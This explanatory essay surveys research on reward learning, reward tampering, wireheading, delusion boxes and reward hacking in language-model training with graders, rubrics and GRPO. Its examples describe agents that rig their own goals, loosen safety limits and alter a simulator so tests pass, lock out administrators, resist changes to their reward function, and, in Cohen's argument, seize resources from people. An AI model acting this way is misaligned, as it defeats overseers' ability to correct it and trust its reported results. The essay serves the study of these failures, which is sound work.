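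How the robot should interpret a human's behaviour depends on whether she is teaching. *Literal or Pedagogic Human?* (2019) compares two mistakes a robot can make. It can take a teaching human's actions literally, or it can look for a lesson in the actions of a human who isn't teaching. The paper proves that the first mistake leads to a better result than the second in any game where both players receive the same payoff.

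Once the robot can learn nothing more about θ, its best policy is to act as if θ equalled its average estimate. De Font-Reaulx suggested in the exchange with Byrnes that an agent unsure of its reward signal would hesitate to do anything irreversible. The result of Hadfield-Menell and colleagues suggests that an agent that maximises expected reward has a reason to keep its options open only if it might learn more later.

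Human behaviour can mislead a robot just as a reward signal can. Everitt and colleagues describe a robot that misperceives a human's actions in one of two states. In that state, the human always seems to be trying to stay, even though she wants to leave. If the robot considers a perception error less likely than a real preference for that state, it stays there forever and never receives evidence from the other state that could correct the mistake.

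### Steering the evidence

An agent that learns its reward function while also acting to maximise it has a reason to distort its evidence, unlike the agent discussed so far, which was only mistaken about it. *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) defines two properties that a learning process should have.

A process is *uninfluenceable* if the reward function depends only on facts about the environment, and the agent's experience merely helps it find out what those facts are. In symbols, some fixed rule P(R | μ) links each environment μ to reward functions R, and after any history h,

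P(R | h) = Σ P(R | μ) P(μ | h)

where the sum runs over the possible environments. A process is *unriggable* if the average reward function that the agent expects to end up with is the same whatever policy it follows. Every uninfluenceable process is unriggable, because an agent can't expect to change a fixed fact by investigating it. The counter at the bin shows why. The robot ends up with a probability of 0.69 in 26% of cases and 0.03 in the other 74%, which averages out at the original 0.2.

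Armstrong and colleagues' example is a child who asks one parent which career to pursue and adopts the answer as its goal. Being a banker brings a reward of 10 and being a doctor a reward of 1. Whether the child can steer the process depends on what it believes about its parents:

| The child's belief | Unriggable? | Uninfluenceable? |
|---|---|---|
| The parents agree, and either career is equally likely | Yes | Yes |
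| Each parent is equally likely to give either answer, independently | Yes | No |
| The mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor" | No | No |

In the second row, the chance of "banker" is one half whichever parent the child asks. But if the parents disagree, the child's choice of parent determines its career. In the third row, the child can choose its goal. It will ask its mother even if doing so reduces the reward by 1 under both the banker and the doctor reward functions, because 10 − 1 is still more than 1.

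An agent can also rig the process by choosing not to learn. In one of Armstrong and colleagues' simulations, the agent could predict that both parents would say "doctor", but as long as it asked neither, its learning rule gave each career a probability of one half. The agent went directly to the banker's money, which it valued at 0.5 × 10 − 0.1 = 4.9, and earned −0.1 under the doctor's reward function.

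Their main theorem is that for every unriggable process, there is an uninfluenceable one, possibly with a larger set of environments, that has the same average reward function after every complete history. The two processes therefore lead to the same optimal behaviour.

Even an uninfluenceable learning process doesn't guarantee that the agent learns the goal its designer intended. Suppose a coin toss will decide whether a chess program plays white or black. The program's goal is to win, but before the toss it can press a switch that reverses the goal. The probability that its goal ends up being a win for white is one half either way, so the process is unriggable. The program still presses the switch, because losing on purpose is easier than winning. By the theorem, some uninfluenceable process leads to exactly the same behaviour.

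Armstrong and colleagues propose basing the goal on what would have happened under a fixed default policy. For example, the agent could maximise the reward function that a person would have written down if nobody had switched the agent on. The agent could still forge a note, but it would learn nothing from the forgery about what the person would have written. But the designer has to settle a great deal in advance, because a learning process that people can modify while the agent is running will almost certainly be riggable.

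### A proxy fixed in advance

The simplest way to stop an agent from influencing its goal is to fix the reward function before the agent starts. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) analyses how much information such a function would need to contain. In the paper's model, a capable agent maximises r̂, a proxy for the designer's true reward function r*. Both functions score outcomes, not the actions that lead to them.

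One example is a coding agent that manages an electricity grid. It receives a proxy reward for having few outages and for passing simulation tests. Most outages occur because safety systems shut equipment down, so the agent loosens the safety limits and then changes the simulator so that its code still passes. An agent acting at random would be unlikely to do this much damage, because it wouldn't be competent enough.

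Marklund and colleagues call performance catastrophic if the true reward falls below a threshold v, which is no higher than the best that an agent with no information could achieve. To stay above the threshold, the proxy must contain at least this much information about the true function, in bits:

I(r*; r̂) ≥ D(v ‖ b) / p

Here p is the highest probability, averaged over environments, with which a capable agent could bring about any particular outcome. The number b is slightly above the average true reward from maximising an arbitrary function. D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how different two probabilities are. The bound is large if arbitrary goals lead to very bad outcomes, or if the agent can rarely achieve any particular outcome. In the second case, the proxy has to identify many safe alternatives.

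The bound depends heavily on these numbers. With v at 0.5, b at 0.001 and p at one in a million, D is about 4 bits and the proxy needs at least 4 million bits, or half a megabyte. That is not much data, although the theorem doesn't show that it would be enough. For the coding agent, Marklund and colleagues suggest terabytes for each outcome and millions or billions of outcomes, which would be prohibitive. Their first theorem also assumes that the reward for one outcome gives no information about the reward for another. A second version lets the agent generalise within groups of similar outcomes, and they argue that the requirement would probably still be very large.

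They also prove that a proxy with little information can be useful if the agent doesn't optimise it too hard. Under mild conditions, there is a proxy and a limit on optimisation with which the agent does better than it would without information. This resembles the case for quantilising and has a similar drawback, since the limit also restricts how much good the agent can do.

The bound applies only to proxies that the designer fixes before the agent learns about its environment. Marklund and colleagues suggest that an agent could do better by updating its proxy as it works, through feedback and questions to the designer, but they leave the conditions for this to future work. Such an agent would be learning its reward function while acting on it. Armstrong and colleagues found that an agent in this situation may avoid asking a question because it expects an inconvenient answer.

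## What would an agent do if it maximised the signal rather than what the function measures?

An agent that treats reward as evidence gains nothing from a reading it knows to be false. For an agent that treats the number itself as success, a false reading is as good as a true one. Holtman's imagined paperclip agent is of this second kind. It chooses whichever plan it expects to put the highest numbers in the registers that store its sensor's count. Three kinds of plan can do this:

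1. Make more paperclips.
2. Modify the sensor so that it sends higher counts.
3. Modify the computer so that higher numbers appear in the registers directly.

The factory's capacity limits the first plan, but not the other two. Suppose the agent can make 5,000 clips per step, or try to set the count to 10¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ with a 1% chance of success. The attempt has an expected reward of 10⁹⁹⁹⁸, so the agent prefers it. Holtman considers the third plan especially undesirable because the agent is mostly indifferent to what happens to the rest of its computer, including any safety software.

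The second and third plans are examples of *reward tampering*, which means influencing the reward function, its inputs or its output instead of doing the task. Researchers often call it *wireheading* when the tampering sets the reward very high, a name that recalls electrodes in the brain. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt and Hutter, 2019) gives Olds and Milner's rats as a real case. The rats pressed a button that stimulated their brains, and neglected to eat and sleep. People with implanted electrodes have behaved in similar ways. But the experimenters fitted the electrodes, and the rats only had to discover what the button did. The experiment shows that an animal can come to seek stimulation instead of food, but not that it would set out to get the stimulation in the first place. An agent that plans with a model of the world could predict the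 effect of tampering before trying it.

### Guarding the reward

One response is to reduce the agent's incentive to tamper. Holtman first caps the reward per step at M, slightly more than the agent could get by making clips without tampering. If M is 5,000 and the discount factor is 0.9, no plan can be worth more than 5,000/(1 − 0.9) = 50,000. An agent that already makes nearly 5,000 clips per step therefore has little to gain by tampering.

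He then surrounds the sensor and the computer with burglar alarms, and subtracts a penalty from the reward whenever an alarm goes off. Suppose the most any plan could earn is 50,000 and the penalty is 10 million. A plan with a 99% chance of evading the alarms has an expected penalty of 100,000, which is more than it could gain, so the agent rejects it.

If the penalty were too large, the agent would divert resources from making paperclips to building defences around the alarmed zones, which could endanger bystanders. Holtman therefore adds a decoy, a button that gives a large reward and has a weaker penalty around it. An agent that finds an easy way past the alarms gets the most reward by pressing this button first, which shuts it down. The decoy works only if the agent ignores the shutdown when planning. All of these measures also depend on the agent predicting their effects accurately.

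Everitt and Hutter look for changes to the agent's objective that remove its reason to tamper, because they think a capable enough agent may eventually get around most barriers.

### A reward function that can change

Their model starts from the fact that some physical system computes the reward, and that the agent may be able to alter this system. The reward at time t is

Rₜ = R(Sₜ; Θₜ)

Sₜ is the state of the rest of the world, and Θₜ is a set of parameters that determines how the implemented function scores that state. Here the agent's actions can affect Θ, which never changes in the standard model.

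The example is a grid on which an agent can push one diamond and three rocks into a goal area. The user wants the diamond there and the rocks kept out. At each step the reward is

Rₜ = Θ_diamond × (diamonds in the goal area) + Θ_rock × (rocks in the goal area)

Θ_diamond starts at 1 and Θ_rock at −1, which matches what the user wants. But each parameter has its own square on the grid, and stepping on that square switches the parameter between −1 and 1. The agent's main options lead to these rewards per step:

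| Plan | Reward signal | Intended reward |
|---|---|---|
| Bring only the diamond | 1 | 1 |
| Bring the diamond and all three rocks | −2 | −2 |
| Switch Θ_rock to 1, then bring everything | 4 | −2 |

An agent that maximises the signal chooses the third plan. The goal area looks the same as under the second plan, and the intended reward is also −2, but the signal is 4.

Everitt and Hutter analyse such cases with *causal influence diagrams*, in which arrows connect each action to the things it affects. This diagram has two routes from an action to later rewards, one through the rocks and the diamond and one through Θ. The user cares only about the first, but a standard agent has an incentive to use both. This incentive indicates what an agent would do if it were capable enough to understand its situation, but an actual agent's behaviour also depends on the training algorithm, the data and chance.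 Here the agent creates the error itself, whereas in the corrupt-reward model the errors were fixed features of certain states.

An agent that tampers with its reward might do more than change one number. In a hypothetical example from the paper, an automated system administrator discovers that its reward depends on a value in the computer's memory, and raises that value. It then locks everyone else out, because anyone with access could lower the value again.

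### Judging the future by today's function

Everitt and Hutter think the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber may have been the first to encounter this problem. In 2007 he described *Gödel machines*, programs that can rewrite any part of their own code, including their reward function. He designed them to evaluate predicted futures with their current reward function. *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (Everitt, Kumar and colleagues, 2019) calls this approach *current-RF optimisation*, where RF stands for reward function.

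A standard agent that plans at time t scores a future by adding up R(Sₖ; Θₖ) for each later step k, using the parameters as they will be at that step. A current-RF agent adds up R(Sₖ; Θₜ), using the parameters at time t throughout. In the grid world, this agent can still predict that switching Θ_rock would make the signal 4. But under the current function, a goal area with one diamond and three rocks scores −2, and the diamond alone scores 1, so the agent brings only the diamond. It has nothing to gain from switching the parameter, although the switch isn't punished.

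The method requires an agent that can predict states and run the reward function on them, as an agent with a reward machine can. The designer might prefer the agent to always use its original function rather than its current one, but then the agent would depend on its memory of that function, which could also change.

The same approach works when a person's feedback determines the function. In an example from Everitt and Hutter, an expert first truthfully tells the agent that the user wants diamonds. The agent then has two actions left. For each, it can try to collect a diamond, which succeeds one time in four, collect a rock, which always succeeds, or ask a fool, who always says "rock". Each successful collection earns 1 if it matches the latest feedback.

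Trying for a diamond twice has an expected reward of 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.5. Asking the fool and then collecting a rock earns 1, so a standard agent does that. An agent that judges both plans by the feedback it already has scores the second plan 0 and tries for diamonds.

### The cost of keeping today's function

Someone else can change a current-RF agent's reward function between steps, so the agent may use different functions at different times. How it responds depends on whether it accounts for such changes when it plans.

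Suppose the user decides that rocks are better than diamonds and is about to set Θ_rock to 1 and Θ_diamond to −1. An agent that foresees the change also foresees that it will then remove the diamond and bring in the three rocks. The current reward function scores that outcome at −3 per step, compared with 1 if nothing changes, so the agent has a reason to stop the user. Stephen Omohundro argued in 2008 that agents generally have an incentive to preserve their reward functions. Laurent Orseau and Mark Ring were among those who later verified this formally, in a 2011 paper on self-modification.

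Everitt and Hutter compare this agent with one that plans as if it will always act on its current reward function. The second agent expects to keep the diamond in the goal area and earn 1 per step whether or not the user changes the function, so it has no reason to resist the change or bring it about. After the change, it plans with the new function and brings in the rocks.

The second agent accepts correction only because it makes a false assumption about its future, and this assumption causes other problems. Suppose the agent can start a diamond-making process that nobody can stop. The user wants only a million diamonds and will try to change the reward function once there are that many. Even if the agent can predict this, it starts the process, because more diamonds are better by today's function. It also has no reason to repair a broken communication line that the user might need to send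 a correction. The first agent would protect its function from accidents and intruders, but the second probably wouldn't. An agent that resists intruders and also accepts correction would need a way to tell which changes come from the user.

Some algorithms may ignore or account for future changes to the agent's behaviour without anyone having intended it. Q-learning may ignore them because its estimates assume the best action in the next state. SARSA, a similar method, may account for them because it uses the action the agent actually takes next.

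In *‘Indifference’ methods for managing agent rewards* (2017), Stuart Armstrong and Xavier O'Rourke describe a broader family of methods that make an agent indifferent to some event, such as someone switching it off. These methods make relatively simple changes to the reward, which designers could apply even when the reward function is too complex for people to understand. Holtman achieves a similar effect by changing the world in which the agent plans. His agent has a working stop button, but the agent chooses its actions using a model in which pressing the button doesn't stop it. It therefore has no direct reason to protect the button or to keep people away from it.

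An agent can still have indirect reasons to keep people from the button or change its reward function. Holtman's agent might calculate that it could get more paperclips by threatening people, and that its threats would work better if they couldn't reach the button. Everitt and Hutter's result has a related exception, because it assumes that the reward function affects the world only through the agent's actions. If other parties could inspect the function and would make contracts only with agents that had a certain kind, an agent might gain by changing its function, even as judged by the current one.

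### The delusion box

Judging outcomes by today's reward function doesn't help if the agent can give that function false inputs. Everitt and Hutter's example is a self-driving car that finds a fault in its GPS receiver, uses it to appear to be at its destination, and stops driving. The function is unchanged and still gives a reward for arriving. In Holtman's design, the reward function is a rule that reads the registers, so changing the sensor or the registers leaves the rule intact. An agent that applied today's rule to its predictions would still prefer changing the sensor or the registers to making paperclips.

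Ring and Orseau, in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, model this kind of tampering with a *delusion box*. Everything the agent observes passes through the box first. At the start the box leaves observations unchanged, but the agent can reprogram it to replace them with anything it likes. They asked which of four idealised agents would use it. All four are variants of AIXI, a theoretical agent that considers every computable environment consistent with its experience and is itself impossible to compute. They differ in what they maximise:

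| Agent | What it maximises | Use of the box |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement-learning | The reward in its observations | Sets the reward to 1 at every step |
| Goal-seeking | Early achievement of a goal that it recognises from its observations | Produces the observations that count as the goal |
| Prediction-seeking | Correct predictions of its next observation | Produces a sequence that is easy to predict |
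| Knowledge-seeking | Information about its environment | Doesn't use it consistently, because it hides information |

The goal-seeking agent shows that replacing the reward signal with a goal doesn't solve the problem if the agent can fake evidence of reaching it.

The agent may use the box without being certain that it exists. Suppose it assigns probability P to the box existing, and would get an average reward of r̄, out of a maximum of 1, without using it. Using the box is worth more than P, because it gives 1 at every step if it exists. Not using it is worth less than P × r̄ + (1 − P) × 1, which generously assumes a perfect reward if there is no box. The agent therefore starts using the box at the latest when P exceeds 1/(2 − r̄). If r̄ is 0.5, this threshold is two thirds.

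Ring and Orseau compare this behaviour with human drug use. Unlike a human drug user, the reinforcement-learning agent can still reason and see what is happening in the world, because it replaces only its reward. The goal-seeking and prediction-seeking agents also have to replace their other observations, which blinds them. Ring and Orseau consider these two agents closer to the human case.

Ring and Orseau then let the environment alter or delete the agent's code. A reinforcement-learning agent with a delusion box receives the maximum reward for as long as its code stays intact, so all it has left to do is protect that code. In a simplified case, its best behaviour is the same as that of an agent whose only aim is to survive. Tampering therefore doesn't necessarily make an agent passive. They present these results as informal arguments rather than theorems, and the agents are far more capable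 than any that could exist.

Before the delusion box was proposed, Eliezer Yudkowsky had argued that one such agent, AIXI, would find ways to control its reward channel, according to the online reference entry *Delusion Box*.

### Scoring a model of the world

Ring and Orseau point out in a footnote that the Gödel machine wouldn't prevent an agent from using the box. Two other proposals change what the reward function takes as input.

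One proposed fix is to score the agent's whole history of actions and observations, which Daniel Dewey called *observation-utility maximisation* in 2011. Ring and Orseau's goal-seeking agent also scores a history, but only of observations, which the box can forge. If the history includes actions, the score can depend on whether the agent reprogrammed the box. Everitt and Hutter show that a suitable function exists whenever some deterministic policy reliably does the task, because the function can give reward only when the agent follows that policy. But a designer who knew the policy could program it into the agent directly.

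Bill Hibbard proposed the other remedy in 2012. With a *model-based utility function*, the agent builds a model of the world from its observations, and the function scores the state of the world as the model represents it. In a version of the grid world, the agent can see only four squares and can attach pictures of diamonds to its camera lens. A function that scores the camera image would count the pictures as diamonds. A good model would represent the pictures as attached to the lens and the real diamond as still outside the goal area, so attaching them would not raise the model-based score.

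*Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014), also by Hibbard, shows with a small example why such an agent would keep its observations accurate. The agent has to match its action to a hidden variable that is either true or false, and scores 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. If its observations make it 90% sure of the variable's value, its expected score is 0.9. If it manipulates them so that they no longer carry any information about the variable, both values are equally likely and its expected score falls to 0.5, whichever action it chooses.

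The obvious weakness of a model-based utility function is that the agent's model may be poor. In *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions*, Hibbard replies that such an agent will fail in much simpler ways. For example, someone who mistakes a pistol for a hair dryer may shoot himself while trying to dry his hair.

This reply covers only part of the problem, because the designer also has to know which part of the model represents the diamond. A learned model may be accurate but hard to interpret. In Everitt and Hutter's example, an agent is 90% confident that the world is in state 1 rather than state 2. One model might record this as (0.9, 0.1) and another as (0.1, 0.9). If further training changed the agent's model from the first form to the second, a reward function written for the first would reward the opposite behaviour.

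Updating the agent's model effectively changes its goal, so the earlier dilemma returns. The agent has a reason to prevent updates if it plans for future changes, but not if it ignores them. Everitt and Hutter think designers could in principle interpret the model, since an agent that ignores future changes has no incentive to distort it. They leave it to future work to turn these proposals into practical algorithms and test them.

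### Whether advanced agents would intervene

The designer of Hibbard's agent tells it what to score. In *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward*, Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022) consider an agent that must learn its goal from its observations. They conclude that this agent can never distinguish the reward signal from what the signal represents.

Their thought experiment begins with a magic box that displays a number between 0 and 1, which correctly reports how good the world is. In Hear This Idea's *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*, a podcast interview, Cohen explains that the box sets aside the problem of measuring how good the world is. The number still has to reach the agent, so someone points a camera at the box, and a program reads the number from the image and passes it on as the reward. Everything the agent has seen then fits both the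 hypothesis that the reward is the number on the box and the hypothesis that it is the number in front of the camera.

Suppose an agent has two hypotheses: its reward is the number shown on a box, or its reward is the number seen by the camera pointed at the box. The agent can test them by putting a piece of paper with a 1 on it in front of the camera. If the box shows 0.4 at the time, the first hypothesis predicts a reward of 0.4 and the second predicts 1. The agent receives 1, which rules out the first hypothesis. No observation can refute the second, because it correctly describes how the reward reaches the agent.

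The agent now does best to keep the paper in place and stop anyone from removing it. Like Ring and Orseau's survival agent, it has no natural stopping point, because each precaution makes the reward slightly more likely to continue. The University of Oxford's *Future AI could present a serious danger to humans* summarises the conclusion that a sufficiently advanced agent would outcompete people for resources such as energy and leave them without enough to grow food.

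The argument rests on six assumptions. Cohen defends them in an essay, *AI X-risk >35% mostly based on a recent peer-reviewed argument*, which also considers how each might fail:

| Assumption | How it could fail |
|---|---|
| 1. The agent forms hypotheses about its environment at least as well as a person does | It may not form any about the source of its reward, if it isn't trying to maximise reward |
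| 2. It weighs the costs and benefits of learning rationally | Its designers could make it pessimistic about the unknown, or keep it close to imitating people |
| 3. It has no strong built-in bias against the camera hypothesis | It may have experience only of a simple, closed world such as chess |
| 4. It can test the two hypotheses cheaply | It may plan only a short way ahead, or no longer receive rewards |
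| 5. If no theoretical argument rules out an achievement, an agent with enough possible actions can probably manage it | Its designers could physically contain it |
| 6. It can beat a less capable opponent if winning is possible | No agent may ever become that capable |

The objection to the first assumption is the most fundamental, because training on reward may not produce an agent that pursues reward at all. Cohen answers with a task that requires pursuing reward. Suppose an agent is repeatedly given an unfamiliar video game, with 50 attempts at each. To do well, it has to test ideas about what produces reward in that game and then act on the best one. He expects an agent that has found this strategy useful to apply it elsewhere. The example shows that some tasks call for reasoning about the source of reward, but it doesn't show that the agent would pursue the signal in every other setting.

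On the second assumption, Cohen accepts that a pessimistic agent would avoid the conclusion, and he has designed such an agent in theory. But he doubts that developers would keep their agents close to human behaviour once agents that departed from it performed much better.

The third assumption depends on what the agent has experienced. Cohen accepts that an agent that has only played chess would find "reward comes from winning" much simpler than a hypothesis about the computer that runs the game and the memory cell that records the result. But most economically useful work takes place in the real world, and he expects advanced agents to start with a model of it from earlier training. The hypothesis about the computer would then need little extra explanation.

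The fourth assumption is less likely to hold if the agent has a short planning horizon, because even a brief test uses up a large share of the time it cares about. An agent that knows it will receive no more rewards can't test the hypotheses at all. Cohen thinks it would give some weight to both hypotheses. It would put a 1 in front of the camera and guard it, and also try to raise the number on the box by improving the world. Neither aim would dominate the other, because the reward can't exceed 1 under either hypothesis.

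Cohen gives his own counterexample to the fifth assumption, a design in which the agent and a human operator are sealed in together for each episode, and any threat to the seal ends the episode. He thinks this could work but expects few developers to make the effort without regulation. On the sixth assumption, he considers it very unlikely that a highly advanced agent would lose a contest with people over resources and infrastructure.

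The argument requires six assumptions to be true of the same agent. Cohen argues that many groups will build advanced agents and that one dangerous agent is enough. If at least ten groups build such agents without trying to violate an assumption, he puts the probability that every agent violates at least one at no more than 10%. Combined with his estimates for laws and other safeguards, this gives at least a 39% chance of existential catastrophe. These are personal judgments, which he describes as biased towards optimism. The thought experiment supports a narrower claim, that an agent which learns its goal from a physical signal, and keeps learning from it, has a reason to investigate whether it can control that signal.

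Cohen also disagrees with Everitt and Hutter about which kind of tampering matters. He calls tampering with the reward function a phantom problem for agents that plan with a model. If such an agent already knows its reward function, it need not treat the function as part of the world that its actions could change. This is close to current-RF optimisation, since the agent plans with the function it has. Cohen takes tampering with the inputs more seriously, and considers the remedy of scoring a model unworkable in general because nobody can write a perfect model of the real world for the agent. Everitt and Hutter do not require a perfect model. Their agent can learn its model, provided that its observations sometimes reveal progress on the task and that the reward function can interpret the agent's beliefs.

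### Two meanings of "reward hacking"

In 2016 Dario Amodei and colleagues used "reward hacking" for any way of obtaining reward without doing the intended task. This covers both reward tampering and *specification gaming*, in which the agent scores well on a reward function it hasn't altered, but in a way the designer didn't intend. The boat that circled through the same targets was gaming its specification. A can robot that drops coffee cups past a light beam is doing the same, because the counter is working as designed.

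Everitt and Hutter distinguish tampering from specification gaming, which they call "reward gaming", by whether the agent changes its objective. An agent normally changes the world to meet its objective, but a tampering agent changes the objective so that the world already meets it, for example by making every state count as a goal state. A gaming agent leaves the objective alone and exploits a mistake in it.

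| What the agent does | What it interferes with | Usual term |
|---|---|---|
| Drops a coffee cup past the light beam | Nothing | Specification gaming |
| Attaches a picture of a diamond to its lens | The function's input | Input tampering |
| Asks a fool for feedback | The feedback that trains the function | Feedback tampering |
| Makes rocks count as +1 | The function's parameters | Reward function tampering |
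| Raises a stored reward directly | The function's output | Reward tampering or wireheading |

Some cases don't fit neatly into one row. Everitt and Hutter also describe input tampering as a type of gaming, because the function stays as the designer wrote it. They mention that some versions of a Super Mario game have a bug that lets a player run arbitrary code by making certain moves. An agent that used the bug to change its score would be following the game's actual rules, as a gaming agent does, but would alter the reward directly.

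It's still useful to know which kind of reward hacking has occurred, because the remedies differ. Current-RF optimisation doesn't solve the coffee cup problem, since the cup scores 1 under the current function. The usual remedy for gaming is to improve the function, perhaps with regular feedback from people who notice the cups in the bin. But this feedback gives the agent something new to tamper with, since it could gain by influencing what those people see or say.

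## What serves as the reward function when a language model is trained?

For a language model, a *grader* plays the same role as the counter at the bin. It is an automated process that takes the model's answer and returns a score. A language model is a neural network that gives a probability for every possible next *token*, which is a word or part of a word. Developers first train it to predict existing text, which involves no reward. In the reinforcement learning that follows, the model writes its own answers and a grader scores them.

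*“Modern” RL for LMs* (Ivison, 2025) treats the language model as the policy, the text so far as the state, each token as an action, and a full answer as an episode. Suppose the prompt asks for 17 × 24 and the model gives the correct answer in three tokens. The reward signal is then 0, 0, 1, as it was for the can robot. Developers usually set the discount factor to 1, so a correct answer earns the same return regardless of its length.

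Zhang, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *The Landscape of Agentic Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, describe the same training but treat the whole answer as a single action, so the prompt is the only state and the episode ends after one step. With a single undiscounted reward at the end, the two descriptions give the same return. The one-step description no longer fits when the model acts as an agent, searching the web or running code, because the result of each search or code run becomes part of the next state. The grader may then also reward progress before the task is finished.

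### Reward models

Nobody can write a formula for a helpful answer, but developers can fit a reward function to people's preferences, as with the clips of driving, by asking people to choose between two of the model's answers to the same prompt. The result is a *reward model*. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, explain that this second neural network is often a copy of the language model with an extra layer that outputs one number, r(x, y), for a prompt x and an answer y. Its training assumes that people choose according to the *Bradley–Terry model*:

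P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = exp(r(x, y₁)) / [exp(r(x, y₁)) + exp(r(x, y₂))]

The predicted probability that a person chooses the first of two answers is the logistic function of the first answer's score minus the second's, as in the usual model for clips. If the scores are 2 and 1, this probability is 0.73. Training adjusts the network to make people's actual choices as probable as possible.

The reward function here is the fitted network, and the reward signal is the series of scores it gives to the language model's answers. The intended function scores answers by how good they are, but the network has only a limited set of comparisons to learn it from. *Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025) warns that reward models tend to overfit to superficial features such as length and formatting, and to the biases of the people who compared the answers.

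A language model can also make the comparisons. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes how the Chinese company DeepSeek trained a model of that name. For its helpfulness reward model, the company used an earlier model, DeepSeek-V3, to compare pairs of answers. It collected four judgments of each pair, shuffled the order of the answers, and kept only pairs with a clear difference in score. It also matched the lengths of preferred and rejected answers across the dataset to make the reward model less likely to favor longer answers. This produced 66,000 pairs. The resulting reward function approximates DeepSeek-V3's judgments, which themselves approximate what people want. DeepSeek found that long training on the reward model's scores could lead to reward hacking, and used them only in the last 400 of the 1,700 steps of its final reinforcement learning stage.

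### Programs that check answers

A program can grade answers in mathematics and code. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) describes these *verifiable rewards* as the output of deterministic checks, such as an exact match with a known answer or a set of software tests. DeepSeek used them to train R1-Zero, a forerunner of R1. The model had to put its final answer in a specified place, where a program could compare it with the correct one. It received a second, equally weighted reward for placing its reasoning between designated tags. During training, R1-Zero's accuracy on problems from the AIME mathematics competition rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. DeepSeek avoided neural reward models for these tasks because it had seen language models exploit them in large training runs.

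The reward function is the checking program together with its answer key or tests, and the reward signal is the result of each check. A designer can read this function line by line, which is impossible with a reward model. But the function covers only part of what the designer wants. A model that reaches 408 through two errors that cancel out gets full marks, and a program with the expected outputs hard-coded can pass its tests. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) points out that being able to check correctness doesn't determine what to reward or by how much, since a designer may also care about style, consistency or length.

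Designers often add terms to the reward function to discourage unwanted behavior. R1-Zero mixed languages in its reasoning, so when DeepSeek trained R1, it added a reward equal to the share of words in the reasoning that were in the target language. This made the model's performance slightly worse but its reasoning easier to read. *C-GRPO* (2026) gives −1 to any answer with fewer than five tokens or fewer than eight different characters, to stop the model from collapsing into degenerate text. A correct answer of just "408" would therefore score −1.

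### Rubrics

A question about chest pain has no answer key to match. Developers can instead write a *rubric*, a list of criteria for a good answer, and have another language model judge whether the answer meets each one. Gunjal and colleagues had a model write between 7 and 20 criteria for every prompt, based on a reference answer. One of their methods combines the judgments in a weighted average:

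r(x, y) = Σ wⱼcⱼ(x, y) / Σ wⱼ

Here cⱼ is 1 if the judge finds that the answer meets criterion j and 0 otherwise. The weight wⱼ is 1.0 for an essential criterion, 0.7 for an important one, 0.3 for an optional one and 0.9 for avoiding a pitfall. If a rubric has one criterion of each kind, an answer that misses only the important one scores 2.2/2.9, or about 0.76. A verifiable reward is the special case with one criterion and a program as the judge. Gunjal and colleagues got their best results overall by instead having the judge read the whole rubric and give a single rating from 1 to 10. With this method, nobody specifies how the criteria combine, so more of the reward function lies inside the judge.

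A rubric-based reward function can therefore go wrong in two parts, the rubric and the judge. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues tested them separately in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026). They trained a small model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, on medical and scientific questions with either a weak judge (GPT-4o-mini) or a stronger one (GPT-OSS-120B). A panel of three still stronger models then judged the answers by the same rubrics. Every 25 training steps, the researchers measured what share of the criteria that the training judge had just begun to credit were rejected by all three panel members.

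With the weak judge, this share rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. The training reward kept rising while the panel's scores levelled off. With the stronger judge, the share stayed between 15% and 28% and showed no upward trend. The most common error was to mark a two-part criterion as met when the answer satisfied only one part.

A stronger judge did not make up for gaps in the rubric. After training with the stronger judge, models that graded by the rubric preferred the trained model's answers, but models that judged overall quality without it preferred the original model's. The trained model's answers were more complete but less accurate, concise and relevant. Mahmoud and colleagues suspect this is because the rubrics mostly rewarded answers for including particular content, which favours long answers with many claims. Their evidence for this is correlational,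 and the panel's verdicts only approximate human judgment.

*A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* argues that training is robust to erroneous rewards. The two findings are compatible if random errors average out but systematic ones, such as regularly accepting answers that meet only half of a criterion, do not.

*A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (Shan and Shao, 2026) describes systems that revise their rubric's criteria or their judge as the language model improves. The same answer can then receive different scores at different times, because the reward function has changed.

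Developers can also use several graders for one product. According to *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), DeepSeek trained separate expert models for areas such as mathematics, coding and agent tasks, each with reward models suited to its criteria for success. It then trained a single model to match the experts' output probabilities. This last stage needs no grader, so the rewards influence the final model through the experts.

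### From the score to the weights

The grader's score is rarely the number that multiplies the update. DeepSeek trained R1 and the V4 experts with *group relative policy optimisation* (GRPO), which samples several answers to each prompt and compares their scores. Each answer i receives an estimated advantage, a measure of how much better it did than the model usually does:

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the group's rewards) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

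Suppose the model answers 17 × 24 eight times and gets it right twice.

1. The checker returns 1 for two answers and 0 for six.
2. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.433.
3. Each correct answer has an advantage of 0.75/0.433, or about +1.73. Each wrong answer has −0.25/0.433, or about −0.58.
4. For each answer, the training program works out which change to the model's weights would make its tokens more probable, and multiplies that change by the advantage. The correct answers become more probable and the wrong ones less probable.

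GRPO gives every token in an answer the same advantage, so it reinforces a mistaken step in a correct answer along with the rest. It also limits how far one batch of answers can shift the probability of a token, regardless of the advantage.

If all eight answers are correct, every reward is 1, the mean is 1 and every advantage is 0, so nothing is reinforced even though every answer received the highest possible reward. Eight wrong answers also produce advantages of 0. *MDP-GRPO* (2026) notes that the calculation discards information about absolute performance. *On the Policy Gradient Foundations of Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) treats this as a benefit, because training automatically concentrates on prompts that the model gets right only some of the time. Ivison describes systems that discard groups whose advantages are all 0 and sample others to fill the batch.

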